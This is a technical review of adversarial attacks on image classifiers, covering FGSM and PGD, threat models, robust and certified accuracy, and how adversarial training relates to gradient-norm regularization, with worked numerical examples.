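# Adversarial training and gradient regularization for robust image classifiers

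## Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, where a model assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the perturbation is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In an extreme case, reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a well-known classifier of the time, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Adversarial training and gradient regularization are two families of training methods meant to prevent such failures. Judging either requires knowing how the attacks work and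 what a published robustness figure measures.

### The classifier and its two gradients

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network, with weights $\theta$, turns this list into one score per class. These scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ are the logits. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one,

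$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which serve as class probabilities, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the same quantity directly in logits:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

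In this form, the loss depends only on the gaps between logits. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The loss depends on the weights and the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The weight gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight, and training uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the change in loss for a small change in each pixel value, with the weights fixed. It has the same shape as the image. If its entry for the red value of one pixel is 0.4, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.004. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing weight gradients, also yields the input gradient with little extra computation. An attacker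 can use the input gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, to explain why tiny perturbations can be enough. If an attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.05 and $\epsilon = 8/255$ give a shift of about 4.8, far more than the gaps of 1 in the example above. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly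 cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.09. A classifier can therefore withstand visible noise and still fail on a perturbation nobody notices. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

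Attacks differ in their goal and in what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack, the usual choice, succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can therefore compute input gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to submit images and see the outputs. Research on defences mostly assumes a white-box attacker, following the old cryptographic principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues go further and ask for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

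Capability is where the norms come in. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is $x + \delta$. Two measures of its size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size that the threat model permits under the stated norm.

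Most results on small images use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 on the rescaled image lets the attacker move each stored number by up to 8. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The green and blue values of the same pixel have the same freedom, as do all the other pixels at once. Values near the ends of the scale have less room, since the result must still be a legal image: a stored 3 can become anything from 0 to 11. The shift is about 3% of the full range. (Older papers often keep the 0 to 255 scale and write $\epsilon = 8$ for the same budget.)

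The $\ell_2$ budget on such images is usually 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, the same 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 each. Moving every value by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. Neither budget contains the other, so robust accuracy under one cannot stand in for robust accuracy under the other.

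Nearly all the figures come from CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust models, set the budgets at 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 0.5 ($\ell_2$) for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) for ImageNet. Researchers chose these values so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the budget.

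Real attackers are not limited to norm-bounded changes. They can rotate a picture, recolour it or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right, but it makes norm-bounded robustness necessary for security, not sufficient.

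### FGSM and PGD

The early attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, which required an expensive optimization for every image. Fixing the budget and asking for the highest loss within it is a more convenient problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attempts this in a single step:

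$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, up where the input gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, no $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of that size could do better, but the loss is nonlinear and the gradient at the clean image describes it only nearby. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, cite an ImageNet result in which FGSM produced error rates of around 63 to 69% across budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The nonlinearity probably explains why a sixteenfold increase in the budget changed the error rate so little.

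Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. (The name comes from minimization; the attack moves uphill on the loss.) In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

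where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm the projection treats each value separately and simply clips it.

Here is one step on the 0 to 255 scale, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. Suppose a red value was 120 in the clean image and earlier steps have raised it to 127. The attacker runs the current image through the network and computes the input gradient, whose entry for this value is positive. Only the sign matters, so the value goes up by 2, to 129. The permitted range is 112 to 128, so the projection reduces the value to 128. Another value began at 60 and is now 55, with a negative gradient entry. It moves to 53, which is within its range of 52 to 68, so the projection doesn't change it. A value that began at 252 and is now 254, with a positive gradient entry, would go to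 256. That is within the budget but above the maximum pixel value, so the attacker clips it to 255. The attacker then repeats the step on the new image.

For an $\ell_2$ budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to unit length, rather than the gradient's signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer.

The number in a name like PGD-7 is the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point within the budget. Seven steps can move each pixel value by up to 14 in total, which is enough to go from the clean image to the edge of the budget and then partly reverse direction.

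PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest possible loss. To see how far it might fall short, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and compared the final losses. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks could exist. The experiment covered only a handful of images and their own networks, and its results cannot be assumed to hold for a defence that distorts the gradients.

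### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in its strict sense, is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Because the budget always includes the zero perturbation, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

No one can compute true robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Even an attacker who keeps to whole-number pixel values has up to 17 choices for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that survive it. This gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy,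 because a stronger attack might succeed on some of the surviving images.

Mądry and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and they attacked it in several ways at 8/255. Each entry gives the percentage of test images the network still classified correctly.

| Attack | Gradients from the network itself | Gradients from a separately trained copy | Gradients from a copy trained on clean images only |
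|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1 | 67.0 | 85.6 |
| PGD-7 | 50.0 | 64.2 | 86.0 |
| PGD-20 | 45.8 | not reported | not reported |

The network has the same weights in every cell. An evaluator who tried only FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points, and one who used gradients from an ordinary network would have concluded that the attacks hardly worked. Evaluators therefore need to report the attack, its settings, the norm, and the budget alongside any robust accuracy.

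Running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them gives a tighter bound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports such a combined score over FGSM, two lengths of PGD and a further attack. It also reports results for AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks that has become the standard strong test. On AutoAttack, the ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard that *Auto-ART* (2026) examined have robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26 to 64% and clean accuracies of 50 to 84%. These robust accuracies are still upper bounds. The best-known reason for such a bound being far too high is gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial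 examples exist nearby.

### Certified robustness

A certificate approaches the same quantity from below. Instead of searching for a perturbation that works, a verification program tries to prove that none exists, by showing that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big( z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta) \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every wrong class } i.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program proves that the correct class has the highest logit under every perturbation within the budget. No attack within that budget can make the classifier mislabel those images, including attacks not yet invented.

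Proving that a classifier is robust can take a lot of computation. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes complete verification, which settles every case but takes impractically long on large networks, from incomplete verification, which is faster but computes a more pessimistic bound on the gap between logits. The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value for each number through the network, layer by layer. The intervals widen along the way, and by the last layer they may overlap even for a safe image. So when an incomplete method fails to verify an image, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

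Melis and colleagues measured accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design, at 8/255. They trained the first on PGD examples. It reached 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they recorded its certified accuracy as approximately zero. They trained the second with interval bounds in its loss to make proofs easier. It reached 53.69% clean accuracy, 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified. The second network's true robust accuracy on that test is therefore between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the first network's is known only to be at most 41.99%. Ten images are weak evidence for "approximately zero", and Li and colleagues report that complete verification can certify high robustness in small networks with strong empirical defences,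 so the time limit probably explains much of the failure. Still, the network that was easier to certify had almost twenty percentage points lower clean accuracy.

The evidence for both families of methods compared here is empirical, and neither provides a certificate of robustness in its usual form. Adversarial training uses an attack to generate new perturbed images during training and fits the weights to them. Gradient regularization adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so that small changes to an image should change the loss only slightly. The comparison has to establish how much of each method's reported robust accuracy remains under strong and adaptive attacks, and how much each method increases training time and reduces clean accuracy.

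## How both methods approximate the worst-case loss

Adversarial training and gradient regularization both try to lower the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is the problem that FGSM and PGD try to solve. The outer minimization is the trainer's problem: choose weights for which even that loss is low on average. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives ordinary training.

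If training could bring this objective close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget. But the inner maximum is intractable to compute for a large network, so both methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attacked image, which never exceeds the true maximum but can fall below it because the attack may miss the worst perturbation. Gradient regularization estimates the maximum from the loss and its gradient at the clean image, and this estimate can be too high or too low.

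### The first-order approximation

Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient at the clean image. For a small enough perturbation, the loss is nearly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the FGSM step is the best attack on a linear loss. It sets each $\delta_i$ to $\epsilon \operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, so each term contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$. Adding them up gives

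$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1 = \sum_i |g_i|$ is the $\ell_1$ norm. So, to first order, training on FGSM images and adding an $\ell_1$ penalty on the input gradient minimize the same quantity.

For other budgets, the dual norm, $\|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} \sum_i g_i u_i$, replaces the $\ell_1$ norm. It is the largest first-order increase in the loss per unit of budget. The dual of the $\ell_2$ norm is the $\ell_2$ norm itself, because the best perturbation points along the gradient. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the input whose gradient entry has the largest absolute value, and the dual norm is that value. For a gradient of $(0.3, -0.4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the predicted increases are 0.07 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, 0.05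 under $\ell_2$ and 0.04 under $\ell_1$.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives this family of penalties from the min-max problem and identifies FGSM as its $\ell_\infty$ member. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) likewise treats several early forms of adversarial training as approximations to a gradient penalty.

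The two methods also make the same weight updates to first order. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the sign function has a derivative of zero wherever it has one, so FGSM training cannot take into account how the perturbation will change as the weights change. It treats $\delta$ as fixed. Differentiating the loss at the perturbed image with respect to the weights then gives approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\, \nabla_\theta g_i.$$

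Differentiating $L + \epsilon\|g\|_1$ gives the same expression, provided no $g_i$ is exactly zero. Holding the perturbation fixed therefore loses nothing at this order.

The weight on the penalty depends on the training recipe. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the losses on the clean and attacked images, which to first order gives $L + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states this equivalence formally for any attack norm and its dual, in the limit of small $\epsilon$. Training on attacked images alone, as Mądry and colleagues did, corresponds to a weight of $\epsilon$ rather than $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$.

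### A linear classifier and a curved loss

Consider a two-class linear classifier with three inputs and weights $w = (0.5, -0.3, 0.2)$. Suppose an image has a score of 0.4 and a positive score is correct. The image's margin, the amount by which the score can fall before the prediction changes, is then 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. This reduces the margin by $0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.1$, which equals $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

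The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, rises from 0.513 to 0.554. At $m = 0.4$, the loss changes by 0.401 per unit of margin. Since $\|w\|_1 = 1$, the input gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.401, and the first-order formula predicts a loss of $0.513 + 0.1 \times 0.401 = 0.553$. The small error comes from the curvature of the logistic loss, since the classifier itself is linear.

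Goodfellow and colleagues explained why training against this attack differs from an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. The attack subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin, inside the loss, so its effect fades as the margin grows. At a margin of 4, the same attack raises the loss by only 0.002, whereas a weight penalty would still add 0.1. On images of handwritten digits, they found that adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$, but a weight penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% training error.

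A similar exact result holds for $\ell_2$ budgets. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) uses the fact that an $\ell_2$ attacker can shift a linear score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ in either direction, which reduces the search over all perturbations to a search over one number. For least-squares regression on Gaussian data, Sabelli shows that the adversarial loss evolves, up to constant factors, as it would under ordinary training with an $\ell_2$ weight penalty, where the penalty strength and learning rate both adapt during training.

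Deep networks are not linear, and the approximation can then fail badly. Suppose that, along one direction of change $v$, the loss is

$$0.1 + 0.5v + 200v^2.$$

At the clean image ($v = 0$), the loss is 0.1 and its slope is 0.5. For a budget of 0.1, the first-order formula gives a worst loss of $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. The true worst loss is 2.15, because the squared term contributes 2. The formula is accurate only for much smaller budgets, because the squared term is already as large as the linear one at $v = 0.0025$.

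The two training methods give different losses here. FGSM steps to $v = 0.1$ and trains on the actual loss there, 2.15. A gradient penalty adds only 0.05 to the clean loss, and training could remove even that by flattening the slope at $v = 0$ without changing the squared term. FGSM training evaluates the loss at only one point, so it may miss a higher loss elsewhere within the budget. But unlike a penalty on the gradient at the clean image, it responds to curvature between the clean image and that point.

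Lyu and colleagues derived a second-order term for $\ell_2$ attacks, $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\|g\|_2^2$, and concluded that such terms mostly duplicate the first-order penalty. However, their derivation approximates the second derivatives of the loss by products of first derivatives, which leaves out the curvature of the network itself. In the example above, their term would be 0.00125 instead of 2.

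### A robustness bound with an error term

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, keep the error of the linear approximation in the calculation. They use a loss $\ell(x)$ that shows directly whether the prediction is right: the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output for the correct class. It is negative when the classifier is correct. Let $\ell_0$ be the value below which the prediction is certainly correct, which is 0 for this loss. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest amount, over all images and all perturbations up to size $\epsilon$, by which the true loss exceeds the linear prediction. Every perturbation within the budget then satisfies

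$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\epsilon).$$

If the right-hand side stays below $\ell_0$, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. Rearranging gives Finlay and Oberman's condition, under which the smallest adversarial perturbation has size at least $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*} \ge \epsilon.$$

A classifier meets this condition if the loss gap $\ell_0 - \ell(x)$ is large, the gradient is small and the first-order error $\omega(\epsilon)$ is small. For the linear classifier above, the gap is 0.4, the dual norm of the gradient is 1 and the error is zero, so the bound guarantees robustness up to a budget of 0.4, which is the exact answer. For the curved loss, suppose that mistakes begin at a loss of 1, which is reached at about $v = 0.066$. The gap is 0.9 and the slope is 0.5, so ignoring the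 error would give a safe budget of 1.8, which is far too large. With the error included, $\omega(0.1) = 2$ makes the left-hand side negative, and the bound correctly guarantees nothing at 0.1.

The loss gap matters because a network can have small gradients without being robust. Dividing all its outputs by ten divides both the gradient and the gap by ten, but every image keeps the same adversarial examples. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain one form of gradient masking.

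The bound concerns the gradient of $\ell$, but gradient regularization usually penalizes the gradient of the cross-entropy. Multiplying the weights and bias of the linear classifier by ten raises the margin from 0.4 to 4, but the predictions stay the same and an attacker still needs a budget of 0.4 to change the label. The $\ell_1$ norm of the logistic loss gradient nevertheless falls from 0.401 to 0.180, so the penalty would decrease even though the classifier is no more robust.

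No one can compute $\omega(\epsilon)$ exactly except for very simple networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling images and perturbations and fitting a distribution to the largest errors. They acknowledge that the resulting bound fails on some test images, so it is a heuristic measure rather than a certificate. The bound is more useful for explaining why a small gradient isn't enough. Its error term is closely related to curvature, which a theorem by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues connects directly to robustness.

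### From a soft budget to a squared penalty

The derivation so far leads to a penalty on the gradient norm, but many implementations penalize its square. Finlay and Oberman obtain the squared version by changing the attacker's constraint. A hard budget makes every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$ free and everything larger impossible. They instead let the attacker choose any size and pay a quadratic cost, so that the inner problem becomes

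$$\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\tau},$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes large perturbations cheaper. To first order, a perturbation of size $r$ gains at most $r\|g\|_*$ and costs $r^2/(2\tau)$. The attacker does best at $r = \tau\|g\|_*$, for a net gain of $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. The square appears because a steeper loss increases both the gain per unit of size and the size worth paying for.

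Curvature can be included if the model and loss are twice differentiable. Let $C$ be a limit on the upward curvature, so that the true loss exceeds the linear prediction by at most $Cr^2/2$. Repeating the calculation shows that the attacker's net result is at most

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau C},$$

provided that $\tau < 1/C$. Above that value, curvature may raise the loss faster than the cost grows, and the argument gives no bound.

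Finlay and Oberman note that a user need not know $\tau$ or $C$, since both are absorbed into the penalty weight $\lambda$. But solving for $\tau$ gives $\tau = \lambda/(1 + \lambda C)$, which stays below $1/C$ however large $\lambda$ becomes. In the curved example $C$ is 400, so the guarantee never covers a $\tau$ above 0.0025. A stronger penalty can extend the guarantee past this limit only if training also reduces the curvature. The assumption of two derivatives also excludes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, and so have a kink at zero.

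*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) trained ImageNet classifiers with the unsquared $\ell_1$ gradient penalty and found that their robust accuracy fell further behind that of adversarial training as the attack budget grew. A widening gap is expected from a first-order approximation, which ignores curvature, but the result doesn't establish that curvature is the cause.

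### Gradient norms and image size

If the first-order increase in loss is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, robustness depends on the size of this norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in newly initialized networks, it grows with the square root of the number of inputs $d$. One neuron connected to every input illustrates why. Standard initialization gives its weights a variance proportional to $1/d$, which keeps signal strength stable from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the magnitudes of all $d$ weights add up to about $\sqrt{d}$.

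Going from 32-by-32 to 224-by-224 images multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and the predicted norm by 7. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier argument, which held the average weight fixed, implies a factor of 49 for the norm as well.

The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at initialization. It assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, and that the weights have zero mean, the standard variance and no correlation between layers. The proof does not cover residual networks, in which shortcuts add a layer's input to its output.

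The assumptions about the weights no longer hold after training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. The square-root growth persisted after ordinary training. PGD training weakened and eventually removed this growth, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

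They also tested whether the two training methods were equivalent. On CIFAR-10, they trained copies of a small convolutional network with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gradient penalties, with the corresponding one-step attacks, and with seven-step PGD. Each penalty and its matching one-step attack produced nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy across a range of strengths. PGD training gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The choice between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ made little difference because the two norms of the gradient were almost proportional in these networks.

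This is good evidence for the equivalence at small budgets. But the attacks in this test could change each value by only 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the linear approximation should be most accurate for such small changes. Gradient norms were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the difference grew as training continued, so a penalty that makes gradients small on the training set may shrink them much less on new images.

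### Adversarial training and the Jacobian

Some forms of adversarial training do not reduce to a penalty on the gradient of the loss. TRADES, one such form, adds a term that compares the network's class probabilities on the clean and perturbed images. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, expand this term for small perturbations. The term reaches its minimum of zero when the perturbation is zero, so the expansion has no first-order part. The leading part grows with $\epsilon^2$ and penalizes a weighted form of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every network output with respect to every input.

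Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove an exact link of this kind for PGD training. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits at an image. Its operator norm,

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q,$$

is the largest change in the logits, measured in the $\ell_q$ norm, that an input change of unit $\ell_p$ size can produce in the linearized network. The theorem states that PGD training is equivalent to penalizing this norm at each training image, under four conditions:

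- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and all perturbations within the budget lie in the same linear region as the clean image.
- The attack maximizes the $\ell_q$ distance between the clean and perturbed logits, not the cross-entropy.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step keeps only the newest gradient direction and discards the previous perturbation.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are 1, 2 or $\infty$.

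Under these conditions, PGD becomes a version of the power method, which finds the direction that a matrix amplifies most. It multiplies a vector by $J$ and then by the transpose of $J$, rescales it, and repeats. Roth and colleagues argue that this explains why FGSM training and input gradient penalties protect poorly against iterative attacks. Both use a single pass through the network, and the cross-entropy fixes how that pass weights the logits, so the resulting direction may not be close to the one that $J$ amplifies most.

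An example with one input $v$ and three classes shows what can go wrong. Let the logits be $2$, $1 + v$ and $-2.5v$, with the first class correct. At $v = 0$ the class probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising $v$ favours the second class and lowering it favours the third, so the two effects nearly cancel in the input gradient of the cross-entropy:

$$0.245 \times 1 - 0.090 \times 2.5 \approx 0.02.$$

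For a budget of 0.9, the first-order formula predicts that the loss will rise from 0.408 to only 0.425. FGSM raises $v$ to 0.9, and the label stays correct. Lowering $v$ to $-0.9$ instead gives logits of 2, 0.1 and 2.25, so the classifier predicts the third class and the loss is 0.889. The gradient penalty does not reflect this vulnerability, even though every logit in this example is exactly linear. The operator norm of the Jacobian, with $q = 2$, is large, at $\sqrt{1^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 2.7$, because the effects on different classes cannot cancel in it.

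Roth and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network. They tuned an operator norm penalty to match the clean accuracy of PGD training, and found the two resulting networks about equally robust to a ten-step attack. They also measured how far the theorem extends beyond a single linear region. After either kind of training, the network stayed close to linear across the whole perturbation budget used in training, so the equivalence held approximately. A normally trained network was much less linear. The theorem therefore probably describes the later stages of training better than the beginning, when the network is not yet smooth.

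Roth and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of gradient penalties is less well supported, since none of the training methods they compared was an input gradient penalty. It also fits poorly with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that penalties and PGD training performed about equally well. The results could be reconciled if one gradient approximates the worst-case loss well at very small perturbation budgets but poorly at larger ones. However, neither paper compares the same methods at both scales. Roth and colleagues report that penalizing the operator norm takes as much computation as PGD training, because finding the most amplified direction also requires repeated passes through the network.

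## Adversarial training: the algorithm and its main variants

Mądry and colleagues established the standard form of adversarial training, which runs PGD on every batch of images against the current weights. Later variants mostly change the loss or try to reduce the computation the attack needs.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, one step of PGD training goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled images.
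2. Add a random perturbation to each image, choosing every entry uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take $K = 7$ gradient-sign steps of size 2/255, projecting back into the budget after each.
4. Compute the weight gradient of the loss at the perturbed images and update the weights.

With a batch of $B$ images and a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

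The trainer computes a new perturbation for each image in every epoch (a full pass through the training set), because the weights keep changing and an old perturbation may no longer work. Mądry and colleagues use a single random start per image in each epoch, since the image gets a new one in the next epoch.

### Why the perturbation can be held fixed

The update treats $\delta_i$ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Writing it as $\delta^*(\theta)$, the chain rule gives two terms:

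$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L(\theta, x+\delta^*(\theta), y) = \nabla_\theta L + \Big(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L.$$

PGD training drops the second term. This is correct at a true, unique maximum, because the term is then zero for every pixel value. If the worst perturbation leaves a pixel value strictly inside its permitted range, the loss must be flat in that direction, since otherwise a small move would raise it further. If the pixel value is at the edge of its range and the loss would keep rising beyond it, a slight change in the weights doesn't move the pixel value. Either the slope of the loss or the movement of the pixel value is therefore zero, so their product is zero.

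Danskin's theorem generalizes this argument. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states it for classifiers: the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation. Unlike the earlier result for FGSM, the theorem does not require the loss to be nearly linear.

The theorem requires the worst perturbation, but PGD only approximates it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the weight gradient can be zero at a perturbation that isn't the worst one, which stalls training even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update still lowers the loss for an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is weaker because the loss may rise elsewhere in the perturbation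 budget. ReLU networks also violate the theorem's smoothness condition, but Mądry and colleagues expect training almost never to reach a non-differentiable point.

Even when the attack is perfect, a training step can raise the worst-case loss if two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose A and B are tied, with weight gradients $(2, 1)$ at A and $(-1, 1)$ at B. A step of 0.1 against A's gradient changes the weights by $(-0.2, -0.1)$. The loss at A falls by 0.5, but the loss at B rises by 0.1, and so does the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate would only make the rise smaller. Lowering the second weight alone would have reduced both losses.

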